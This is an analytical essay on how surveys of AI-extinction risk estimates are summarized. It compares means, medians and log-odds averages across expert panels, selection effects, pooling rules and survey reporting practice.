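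The newest figures for AI researchers are from December 2024. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, according to Portfolio, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. Respondents gave 1,489 answers in total to three versions of the extinction question. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same total and the same averages after rounding.

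| Group and date | Outcome in the question | Answers | Mean | Median | Mean ÷ median (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any time | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 3.2 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Part of 1,489 | 18.3% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Bensinger's respondents, 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI does not do what its deployers intended | 44 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
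| Clarke and colleagues' respondents, 2021 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 75 | 23% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 59 | 34.1% | 25% | 1.4 |
| Harvard audience before the event, March 2026 | As for AI researchers, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 89 | 50.5% | 40–60% band | About 1.0 |
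| The same audience afterwards | The same | 89 | 56.9% | 60–80% band | About 0.8 |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 29 | – | 3% | – |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 88 | – | 0.38% | – |

The outcomes in the survey questions differ almost as much as the groups surveyed. Only the tournament had a question about extinction alone. Bensinger's wording and Clarke and colleagues' definition of an existential catastrophe both include futures in which humanity survives but loses most of what it could have achieved. The summit's question is the only one that isn't limited to AI.

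The deadline in the question also affects the estimates. When Clarke and colleagues asked about the next 50 years instead of all time, the mean fell from 23% to 12% and the median from 10% to 5%. A 100-year deadline made less difference in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the mean was 14.4% with the deadline and 16.2% without it, and the median was 5% either way.

Two other recent exercises don't belong in the table because they asked about milder outcomes. In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek digest of a Bloomberg article. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts, run by two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100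 billion in losses. A person could give either outcome a high probability and still think extinction very unlikely.

### Five times as high, or twice as high

The next table compares the summit attendees with both rounds of AI researchers.

| Summit attendees minus or divided by AI researchers (own calculation) | Medians | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the 2023 survey | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Difference from the 2023 survey | 20 points | 18 points |
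| Ratio to the 2024 survey | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Difference from the 2024 survey | 15 points | 16 points |

The factor of five appears only in the ratio of the medians, and only with the older survey. The difference in percentage points is nearly the same for the medians as for the means. Using the December 2024 survey instead, which is closer in time to the summit, halves the ratio of the medians because the researchers' median had doubled by then, but it barely changes the ratio of the means.

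The ratio between the two surveys' log-odds averages depends on how an analyst treats the researchers' answers of zero. The summit had no zeros, since its lowest answer was 5%. The middle half of its answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the midpoint of those two figures in log-odds is 29%, which is a rough guide to its log-odds average (own calculation). That is nearly six times the running example's 5%, but a lower floor for the zeros could make the ratio much larger.

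The summit's broader question probably inflates all these ratios. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. If AI accounted for four fifths of every attendee's estimate, the median for AI would be 20% and the mean 27%, or 4 times and 1.7 times the 2023 figures (own calculation). The summit's deadline lowers the ratios, since the researchers' question had none. Attendees also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not be bad in itself.

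The two 2021 surveys should be easier to compare, because they went to several of the same organizations in the same year. But Bensinger's median was three times as high as Clarke and colleagues', and his mean was 1.7 times as high. Clarke and colleagues' survey should have had the higher estimates, because its question also covered people misusing AI and Bensinger's didn't.

Part of the difference comes from who answered. Of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, five were at MIRI, and those five had a mean of 80%. Only one of the 43 people who gave Clarke and colleagues an affiliation worked there. Without the five, Bensinger's mean falls from 40% to 35% (own calculation). The 22 people who named another employer had a mean of 27.8% and a median of 26%. Their median is 2.6 times that of Clarke and colleagues' respondents, but their mean is only 1.2 times as high, so the two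 groups of specialists nearly agree when compared by their means.

The answer format may explain some of the remaining gap between the medians. Bensinger asked respondents for a number, while Clarke and colleagues gave them a list of options that started at 0.0001%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger suggested that such a list makes low answers look more normal. If so, it could have led people in the middle of the group to choose lower figures without changing the answers of the most worried, which would lower the median more than the mean. Nobody has tested this by giving both formats to the same population.

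Comparisons between the tournament's groups usually use medians, and the AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio of the means could be quite different. If one of the 88 superforecasters had answered 50%, that answer alone would have contributed 0.57 percentage points to the group's mean, which is more than the group's median (own calculation).

### Averages that lose their labels

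Readers often see these figures without knowing which average they are. IFLScience reported a "mean prediction" of 5% for the 2023 survey, and the same mean for the version of the question with a 100-year deadline, but 5% is the median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI risks, gives the mean for that 100-year version as 14.4%. A reader who believed both labels would think that two surveys had produced estimates nearly three times apart, when both figures summarize the same answers.

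A median estimate can also be misreported as a share of respondents. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median AI researcher in 2016 gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* evidently refers to the same result when it says that 5% of 1,634 experts predicted such an outcome. AI Impacts lists only 352 respondents for that year, so 1,634 is presumably the number of people invited. The misreported version suggests that the other 95% of experts don't take the risk seriously, whereas a median of 5% means that at least half of respondents gave such an outcome a chance of 5% or more.

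IDM writes that the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. That figure was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was about an eighth as large.

Lists of famous people's estimates have the further problem that someone chose whom to include. Next to the survey's mean, *The AI Risk Spectrum* prints estimates from eleven well-known figures, ranging from 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI). If we use the midpoint of each range, and the limit itself where only a limit is given, the mean is 41%, the median 20% and the log-odds average 36%. LeCun is the only one below 10%, and without him the mean is 45%, the median 33% and the log-odds average 57% (own calculation). The list's mean is about three times the survey's 100-year mean with or without him, but its median goes from four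 times the survey's median to almost seven times. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also points out that the people on the list were estimating different outcomes.

### Rankings that reverse

Changing the average can also change which group looks more worried. Suppose nine people in one group say 1% and the tenth says 90%, while all ten people in another group say 5%. The second group's average is 5% by all three methods. The first group has a higher mean, 9.9%, but a lower median, 1%, and a lower log-odds average, 2.0% (own calculation).

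The choice of average also reverses a comparison between real sets of answers. The language models' answers in Kauk's study have a mean and a median of about 10%. Their median is twice that of the human researchers in 2023, but the researchers' mean is 1.6 times the models'. Both groups answered the same question, so the wording can't explain the reversal. The researchers just disagreed more, with a standard deviation five times as large.

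In the logit-normal model, a group with a median of 10%, twice that of the running example, has the same mean as the running example if its standard deviation is 1.4 instead of 2.4. If its members agree more closely than that, its mean is lower than the running example's despite the higher median (own calculation).

The right ranking depends on the purpose. Comparing medians shows how typical members of each group differ, while comparing means takes full account of every person's probability.

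### Changes from year to year

AI Impacts asked about the long-run effects of advanced AI in both 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues report that the mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9% between the two years. The share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016.

So concern either fell by a third or didn't change, depending on the average. The median stayed the same because many respondents answered 5%. In 2022, 48% of respondents answered 10% or more, so a few more worried respondents would have raised that year's median to 10%, and concern would have appeared to fall by half in 2023. When the 2023 answers are ranked, the middle respondent is nearer the lower end of the group that answered 5%.

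If answers did not cluster at certain values, those two shares would imply that the median fell from about 9% to between 5% and 7%, depending on how widely opinions are spread (own calculation for standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.4). The two sets of answers therefore do differ, even though the median did not change.

It's less clear that the difference reflects a change of mind. The 2022 survey had about 700 respondents from two venues, and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six, as AI Impacts explains. Most of the questions were the same, but many of the people invited in 2023 would not have qualified a year earlier.

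Suppose authors from the two original venues still had a mean of 14% in 2023 and made up half of the sample. Authors from the four new venues would then need a mean of 4% for the overall mean to be 9%. If the original venues supplied only a quarter of the sample, the mean among authors from the new venues would need to be 7.3% (own calculation). A gap between 14% and 4% seems too large for researchers in neighbouring parts of one field, but a gap between 14% and 7.3% is more plausible. Recalculating the 2023 mean for authors from the original venues alone would show how much of the fall remains without the new venues.

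Dropout is a weaker explanation. Only 73% of the respondents finished the 2022 survey, and people with little interest in the subject may have been the first to leave. But even if the missing 27% would all have answered 0%, their absence would have raised a true mean of 9% only to 12.3% (own calculation), which is still short of 14%.

Between October 2023 and December 2024, by contrast, the median answer to the main extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% on the main question in 2023, and 51% across all three versions of the question in 2024. That small increase took the share past half, so the median moved from the cluster of answers at 5% to the cluster at 10%.

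The median did not change in 2023 and doubled in 2024, while the mean fell sharply and then rose slightly. The two pairs of figures come from different questions, so they don't form a single series. The response rate also fell, from 15% to 10%. Portfolio reports that researchers at leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Either change could have affected the averages.

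The Harvard event avoids the problem of changing samples because the same 89 people answered before and after it. They heard a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI could cause extinction, followed by a moderated conversation and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 29 participants raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change theirs.

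The mean rose by 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by a whole band, or 20 points (from 50% to 70%) if each band counts as its midpoint, even though more than half the audience did not change their answers. It could jump this far because many participants shared each band, and the middle participant happened to be near the edge of one of these groups. With finer bands, the median would probably have risen by less, or at least in smaller steps.

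### Does a small gap between mean and median reveal selection?

A small gap between the mean and the median may suggest that respondents are a selected group, but it doesn't prove that they are. In the last column of the survey table, the ratio of mean to median is 3.2 for the AI researchers of 2023, who come from a broad profession. It is 1.4 for the summit attendees and 1.3 for Bensinger's respondents, whose work is a reason to expect concern. Removing the lowest half of the running example cuts the ratio from 3.2 to 1.5, and keeping only the most worried tenth brings it to almost exactly 1.

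The 2023 survey provides direct evidence against this test. AI Impacts explains that respondents were randomly assigned versions of the extinction question, so selection affected each group alike, apart from chance differences. Selection therefore can't explain why the ratio is 3.2 for the main question but 1.9 for the version about losing control of AI. The second ratio is lower mostly because that version's median fell at 10%, an answer many respondents gave.

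A jump in the median from one heap to another would also mislead anyone who applied the test over time. The mean-to-median ratio for the main question fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.8 in 2024, almost entirely because the median moved from 5% to 10% while the mean hardly changed. Because the response rate also fell by a third, the lower ratio could be mistaken for a sign that less worried respondents had dropped out.

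The gap between mean and median also narrows when respondents agree, which is why the ratio for Kauk's language models is only 1.02. Selection can also widen the gap. If people with high estimates are somewhat less likely to take part (the graded-selection model with λ = −0.1), the running example's mean falls to 11.9% and its median to 2.9%, so the ratio rises from 3.2 to 4.1 (own calculation). By this test, a survey that many worried people avoided would appear less selected than one that reached everybody.

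### The summit as a test case

The summit attendees' answers are useful here because we know something about their spread as well as their averages. Nobody answered below 5%, and nine people, or 15%, answered 70% or more. We can therefore see which kinds of change to the running example would make it resemble the summit's answers.

The next table tries three changes, each of which raises the median to 25%:

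- In the truncated group, the lowest 56% of the population are missing, which removes everyone below about 7%.
- In the shifted group, nobody is missing, but everyone's odds are 6.3 times as high.
- In the closer group, everyone is present and the typical estimate is higher, but people also agree more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds instead of 2.4.

| | Summit | Truncated group (own calculation) | Shifted group (own calculation) | Closer group (own calculation) |
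|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Mean | 34% | 34% | 36% | 31% |
| Mean ÷ median | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Middle half | 14–50% | 13–50% | 6–63% | 11–48% |
| Share at 70% or more | 15% | 13% | 21% | 10% |
| Share below 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 11% |

Readers can't distinguish these groups using the first three rows. With 59 answers, the standard error of the summit's mean is about 3 points, so all three models fit it. A reader with only the mean and the median couldn't tell whether more than half of a population was missing or nobody was.

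The rest of the table is more informative. None of the 59 attendees answered below 5%. In a random sample of that size from the shifted group, we would expect about 13 such answers, and the chance of none is less than one in a million. In a sample from the closer group, we would expect about six, and the chance of none is roughly 1 in 900 (own calculation). The truncated group matches every row well.

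The missing low answers are evidence about the shape of the distribution rather than about selection itself. They favour a floor near 5%, whatever produced it. In the graded-selection model, if the chance of attending roughly doubled each time a person's odds of catastrophe rose tenfold (λ = 0.32), the attendees drawn from the running example would have exactly the same distribution as the shifted group. The missing low answers therefore count equally against that kind of selection and against a group that is more worried for other reasons.

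Several things could produce a floor. The organizers may not have invited people with lower estimates, or such people may never have entered the field. Attendees with very low estimates may have been less willing to let the organizers publish their answers. The question could also have removed low answers because it covered every cause, not only AI. Someone who gives AI a 1% chance of ending humanity might reach 5% overall after adding engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

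People may also have started below 5% and changed their minds once they worked on the subject. Arguments can move people quickly, as they did at the Harvard event. Among the 15 participants who had previously heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates during the event and none lowered them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that they had just heard a one-sided talk and may have felt pressure to agree with it. One evening is also weak evidence of how views develop over a career.

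Critics of the summit survey raised both explanations, objecting that the organizers invited people partly for their existing views and that attendees had read memos by prominent colleagues before the survey. An organizer accepted the first point but replied to the second that many attendees had probably answered before they read much. The dispute was mainly about which risks the field should prioritize.

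The 0% figure is also an uncertain estimate of the share of all attendees who held estimates below 5%. If that share were 5%, a random sample of 59 would still include none of them about one time in twenty (own calculation).

Separating selection from persuasion would require knowing what people believed before they joined the field, and what those who stayed out or left believe now. Organizers could ask newcomers to training programmes for their estimates, then repeat the question a few years later to everyone who had applied, including those who went into other work. If newcomers' estimates on their first day already resemble those of the summit attendees, selection came first. If newcomers start with estimates like those of other AI researchers, and the estimates rise only among those who stay, the later answers from those who left would show whether the work changed people's minds or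 the less worried left.

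## Which average should be used to combine the opinions of a selected panel?

It could take years to find out whether the most worried panels selected people who were already worried or persuaded their members to worry. Meanwhile, anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs a single probability. In the running example, the median and the log-odds average are both 5%, while the mean is 16%. Forecasting researchers disagree about which average is more accurate.

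### The case for the log-odds average

Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, recommends the log-odds average as the default, partly because he thinks the mean wastes information from people whose estimates are extreme but well founded. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10%, and an insider with privileged information puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 5% and the log-odds average is 1.04%. If the insider had said 1 in 10,000, the log-odds average would be 0.33%, but the mean would still be about 5%.

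Another reason is external Bayesianity. A pooling rule has this property if updating each expert's estimate on new evidence and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling first and then updating, whenever the experts agree on how strong the evidence is.

Suppose two experts put the probability of an event at 10% and 50%, which are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. They then see evidence that both consider nine times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each multiplies their odds by nine, so their estimates rise to 50% and 90%.

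| Order (own calculation) | Log-odds average | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Update first, then pool | 75% | 70% |
| Pool first, then update | 75% | 79.4% |

A group that pools by log-odds therefore behaves like one person who follows Bayes' theorem. Sevilla cites a 1984 proof by Christian Genest that only log-odds averages, with equal or unequal weights, have this property. The proof must rely on further conditions, because the median of an odd number of estimates also has this property on a yes/no question. If new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by nine, the same person stays in the middle, so the median odds are also multiplied by nine.

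Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds* treats external Bayesianity as a flaw in any rule that always gives experts equal weight. When new evidence appears, the experts who thought it more likely should gain weight. Suppose the evidence in the example had a 90% chance of appearing if the event will happen and a 10% chance if it won't. The expert who said 10% then gave the evidence an 18% chance of appearing, and the expert who said 50% gave it a 50% chance. If the weights are proportional to those chances, the second expert counts 2.8 times as much as the first, and the weighted mean of their updated estimates is 79.4% (own calculation). Pooling first gave the same figure, so the mean also passes the test if its weights are updated on the evidence.

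### The case for the mean

The philosopher Toby Ord often prefers the mean when the probability will be used to calculate an expected value. He compares a certain gain of 10 with a gamble that pays 500 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two experts put p at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the mean of their estimates (5.05%) and about 5 using the log-odds average (about 1%), so it is better than the certain gain only if the mean is used.

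Ord then lowers the second estimate to one in a billion. The mean hardly changes, but the log-odds average falls to about 1 in 95,000 (own calculation), so the gamble would be a bad choice even if the prize were 1,000 times as large. Ord calls this crazy, since one of the two experts still gives the gamble a 10% chance of success. A precaution against catastrophe is a similar gamble, because it helps only if the danger is real. If its supporters used the log-odds average, one sceptic with a low enough estimate could rule it out, however large the possible loss.

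Ord reasons as if one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be the right one. The chance of the event is then the mean of their estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the same argument about someone who has several rival models and believes one is roughly correct.

Mennen also objects that log-odds averages of the probabilities of all possible outcomes may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, each outcome should get one third, which is what the mean gives. The log-odds averages are 32.5% each, or about 97% in total, and the medians are 25% each, or 75% in total (own calculation). AI Impacts' question about the long-run effects of advanced AI also divides the possibilities into outcomes of which exactly one will happen, so only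 the means of its answers are certain to total 100%.

One could scale the log-odds averages up until they total 100%, but Mennen objects that this would raise A's probability from 32.5% to 33.3% merely because someone had also asked about B and C. Sevilla at first counted the example against the log-odds average, but later changed his mind, arguing that merging outcomes is not a natural operation in Bayesian reasoning. That argument is weak for surveys of AI risk, because their organizers often merge outcomes, such as extinction and permanent disempowerment.

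The mean can also be badly wrong. A reader of Mennen's essay imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket seem worth buying. Another reader offers a case with the same numbers in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether someone with an unusually high estimate of AI catastrophe is more like the confused lottery player or the person who looked up the answer.

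Ord doesn't recommend the mean for every purpose. Suppose two experts put an institution's chance of failing each year at 10% and 0.1%. The mean, 5.05%, implies that it will last about 20 years, and the log-odds average implies about 100. If the two experts are equally likely to be right, the expected lifespan is the average of 10 and 1,000 years, or 505. Ord proposes working out the consequences of each estimate separately and averaging those, which avoids choosing a single annual probability.

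### Scoring rules

The computer scientist Eric Neyman, co-author of a paper on the subject, connects each average with a way of scoring forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score, written as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better for both.

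In the earlier example, the experts gave forecasts of 10% and 50%. Someone who knows nothing else could pick one expert at random and copy their forecast. The expected Brier score would be (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53 if the event happens and (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30%, the mean, lowers the score by 0.04 in both cases, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. A forecast of 35%, for example, improves the score more if the event happens but less if it doesn't. Under the log score, the forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement is 25%, the log-odds average.

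| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier: copy a random expert | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Brier: forecast the mean, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Log: copy a random expert | 1.498 | 0.399 |
| Log: forecast the log-odds average, 25% | 1.386 | 0.288 |

Neyman expects the log-odds average to do better under both the log score and the Brier score, so he doesn't conclude that forecasters should match their average to their scoring rule. He thinks the choice of average and the choice of score should both depend on how much differences between very small probabilities matter. The log score treats 0.01% and 1% as far apart, while the Brier score treats them as nearly equal.

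With AI catastrophe, how much the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters depends on what the rest of the panel believes. If everyone agreed, a risk of 1% would justify about a hundred times as much spending as a risk of 0.01%. But if half the panel says 50%, moving the sceptical half from 1% to 0.01% lowers the expected loss by only about 2% (own calculation).

### What the tests found

Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested several pooling rules on forecasts that about 1,300 people made on 69 geopolitical questions. The log-odds average had a better Brier score than the mean or the median, and an extremized version, which multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1, did best. Sevilla also cites a comparison on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website.

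| Average | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, more weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds average | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |

The log-odds average came first in both columns, but giving recent forecasts more weight improved every average more than switching from the mean to log-odds did. In a later comparison on the most recent 330 questions, which also gave recent forecasts more weight, the log-odds average led the mean by only 0.004. In a 1978 experiment, David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 trivia questions and found little difference between the log-odds average and the mean. Sevilla points out that Seaver's participants gave probabilities between 5% and 95%, a range in which the averages are usually close.

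Mennen attributes the log-odds average's success to underconfident forecasters, whose estimates were too close to 50%. The log-odds average is usually nearer to 0% or 100% than the mean, so it partly corrects this error. Sevilla tested this explanation by extremizing both averages on Metaculus questions, each by the factor that worked best for it. Their Brier scores were then identical, though the log-odds average still had a slightly better log score. He warned that he had chosen and tested the factors on the same questions. Even so, the tie suggests that Mennen's explanation accounts for most of the difference in Brier scores.

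The log-odds average can beat the mean even when no individual expert is underconfident. In a simulation posted under *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a probability starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives. Each simulated expert reports its value at a random moment, and nobody knows whose report is the latest. The experts are all well calibrated, but the log-odds average still beats the mean because it gives extreme reports more influence, and later reports tend to be both more extreme and better informed.

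In that simulation, extreme estimates indicate knowledge because everyone starts from 50%. Mennen gives an example where the less extreme estimate indicates knowledge. One expert gives every possible sequence of 20 coin flips the same chance, about one in a million, while another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert claims to know something unusual about the coin. Similarly, if most people would consider human extinction extremely unlikely before hearing any arguments, someone who estimates 10% may have more information than someone who estimates one in a million, or may at least be claiming to have more.

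### How far the tests reach

All the real-world tests use questions whose answers became known. The script for the Metaculus comparison also places every forecast on a scale from 1% to 99%, so the comparison can't show how well an average works for estimates of one in a thousand or a million. About half the estimates of AI extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were 1% or lower.

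A finer scale would help only a little if researchers kept using the Brier score. If an event's true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% scores only about 0.00008 worse on average than a forecast of 0.1%. That is a hundredth of the difference between the Brier scores of the mean and the log-odds average in the equally weighted Metaculus comparison (own calculation). A more relevant test would use the log score and include only questions on which forecasters disagreed by several powers of ten.

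The existing tests are good evidence for using the log-odds average on ordinary questions with many experienced forecasters. Applying them to extinction requires assuming that people make the same kinds of error with tiny probabilities as with moderate ones. We can't check this directly, because if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

### When the truth lies outside the estimates

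Any average falls between the lowest and highest estimates, but the best answer is sometimes outside that range. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence favours "no" by 3 to 1. Together, the evidence favours "no" by 9 to 1, so the right answer is 10%. If they had started at 10% and both risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%.

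Ord describes a card game in which no average works. Three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Any average of their estimates is 50%, but the estimates show that neither of them holds the king, so the third player is certain to win.

Extremizing is meant to allow for separate evidence, but it pushes every estimate away from 50%. A factor of 1.5 turns a pooled estimate of 5% into 1.2%. Suppose two people both started at 0.1% and rose to 5% on independent evidence. Combining their evidence would give 73% (own calculation), so extremizing would move the estimate in the wrong direction. AI experts share much of their evidence, so the correct adjustment would be far smaller, but its direction would still depend on their starting estimates,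 which surveys rarely collect.

The best extremizing factor is also uncertain. In the equally weighted Metaculus comparison, a factor of 2.5 made the log-odds average slightly worse. Sevilla later found that a factor of 1.5 improved it on recent questions. The person who ran the original comparison replied that some factor will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated. When he chose each factor using the previous 100 questions, the extremized and ordinary log-odds averages performed almost equally well over the next 200 or so.

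### Exceptions to the default

Sevilla's later guidance keeps the log-odds average as the default but allows several exceptions:

- Use the mean to combine models that make mutually exclusive assumptions.
- Exclude badly calibrated outliers where possible, and otherwise use a method that resists them, such as the median.
- Consider extremizing if the same community's past forecasts were underconfident.

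He adds that weighting forecasters by their record and by how recently they updated seems to matter more than the choice of average. He calls all this his best guess.

It isn't obvious which of these cases applies to AI catastrophe. Most respondents probably intend to give an overall judgement, which favours the log-odds average. But four months of discussion in the tournament barely changed the views of the specialists or the superforecasters, so the two groups may be reasoning from incompatible assumptions. If so, Sevilla's guidance favours the mean, at least for combining the two groups. The mean of the group medians, 3% and 0.38%, is 1.7%, and their log-odds average is 1.1% (own calculation). The other two exceptions depend on a record of past accuracy, which nobody has for extinction.

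### What selection adds

All these arguments take the panel's membership as given. If we assume that one member is right and each is equally likely to be that person, inviting twice as many worried people makes it more likely that a worried person is right, even though nobody has learned anything new. The log-odds average has a similar problem, because ten colleagues who learned the same argument from the same teacher count as ten separate opinions.

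Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, so using a slightly lower average helped at first. The geometric mean of their probabilities, which is a little lower than the log-odds average, had a better Brier score, 0.128 against 0.130. When Sevilla repeated the test later, the advantage had disappeared, and he withdrew his advice to use the geometric mean. Forecasters could detect the bias, and notice when the correction stopped working, only because hundreds of questions had known answers.

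Without known answers, adjusting the respondents' estimates doesn't recover the estimates of the people who are missing. Extremizing by 1.5 also multiplies the shift that selection causes in the pooled log-odds by 1.5. When the lowest half of the running example is missing, extremizing lowers the log-odds average from 5.0% to 1.2% for everyone and from 26.3% to 17.6% for those who remain. The selected sample's figure is then 15 times the population's, instead of about five times (own calculation).

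Trimming the same share from both ends does little about a loss at one end, as the next table shows.

| Running example (own calculation) | Arithmetic mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 16.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Lowest half missing | 30.7% | 21.0% | 26.3% |
| Lowest half missing, then a tenth trimmed from each end | 27.0% | 21.0% | 23.4% |

Weighting can correct for selection if the organizers know each respondent's chance of inclusion. They weight each response by the inverse of that chance, so someone with a 10% chance counts as ten people and someone with a 50% chance counts as two.

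Suppose a field has 800 people who say 1% and 200 who say 30%. People in the first group have a 10% chance of being in the sample, and people in the second have a 50% chance. The sample then contains about 80 people from the first group and 100 from the second.

| Two-group example (own calculation) | Arithmetic mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 6.8% | 1% | 2.1% |
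| Sample, unweighted | 17.1% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Sample, correct weights | 6.8% | 1% | 2.1% |
| Sample, if the analyst thinks the second group's chance was 25% | 10.7% | 1% | 3.4% |

Correct weights fix all three averages, and even the wrong weights in the last row remove more than half the error in each. Weighting makes the result less precise, because the 80 people in the first group represent most of the field. It also can't correct for people who had no chance of being included, since there are no such respondents to give extra weight to.

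Organizers know each researcher's chance of being included only when they control who takes part. They can decide to invite one researcher in ten, but they can't set the chance that an invited researcher will answer. Weights estimated from employers or citation counts would still not correct for the effect of researchers' opinions on who takes part.

Even perfect weights only make a panel representative, which doesn't always make it a better guide to the truth.

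### An applied case: 1.6% or 9.7%

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by Bates, shows how much the choice of average can matter. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can do. They gave probabilities for six steps that would together lead to an existential catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, assuming that someone builds AGI.

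Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a program picked one of the 42 respondents' answers at random for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers together. The log-odds average of the results was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure. A critic argued that the headline should have been the mean, 9.7%.

The figure is as low as 1.6% only because the products vary widely and the smallest ones have so much influence on the log-odds average. Bates attributes it to one low answer pulling down the whole product, which high answers to the other steps can't offset. This is true of each product, but it doesn't lower the mean. With independent draws, the mean of the products equals the product of the six steps' means, apart from chance variation. Bates reports that about 5% of the artificial forecasts are 50% or higher, and these alone add at least 2.5 percentage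 points to the mean, more than the entire 1.6% (own calculation).

Another critic gives the example of a bet that wins 80 dollars or loses 20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean chance is 25%, which implies an average gain of 5 dollars, while the log-odds average of 9.0% implies an average loss of 11 dollars (own calculation). Someone who took many such bets would gain about 5 dollars per bet, so the mean is the right average to use here. If Bates's artificial forecasts represent equally likely possibilities in the same way, 9.7% is the better figure for decisions.

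But Bates's method of producing those forecasts is also open to doubt, because it mixes answers from people who disagree on every step. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps 10% and another gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a program instead picks each step's answer at random from either person, the mean falls to 2.6% (own calculation). Bates later recalculated the averages with each respondent's six answers kept together and got a log-odds average of about 2.3% and a mean of about 17.3%, which shows that mixing had lowered the mean by more than two fifths.

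None of these figures corrects for who answered. When asked directly for the overall risk, the 14 respondents who described themselves as experts gave an average of 39.1%, compared with 23.2% for everyone. Bates suggests that worried people are more likely to become experts. If another 42 people had ignored the survey and would all have put the risk near zero, including their estimates would halve the 17.3% mean to about 8.7% (own calculation).

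### What a survey should publish

Bates wanted readers to pay more attention to the distribution of estimates than to any single average, and that advice also suits ordinary surveys. A reader who wants to combine the answers differently needs more than a headline figure. A survey of catastrophe estimates should therefore publish:

- the arithmetic mean, the median and the log-odds average, each under its own name;
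- the 5th, 10th, 25th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles, and the share of people at the most common answers;
- the number of answers of exactly 0% and 100%, and how the log-odds average treats them;
- how the organizers chose whom to invite, and how many people they invited, how many opened the survey and how many answered the question;
- the exact wording, and the individual answers with names and identifying details removed.

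Percentiles show whether a high mean comes from a few people who are nearly certain of catastrophe or from higher estimates across the panel. Readers can use the numbers of people invited and responding to calculate worst-case limits for the mean. With the individual answers, they can also try other floors, weights and averages, and check any table that looks wrong.

Removing names may not be enough to protect people in a small panel. For example, colleagues could recognize the only senior researcher from a company. Organizers can publish the estimates without job details or group those details into broad categories. They should also ask panelists for permission before they answer and report how many refused.

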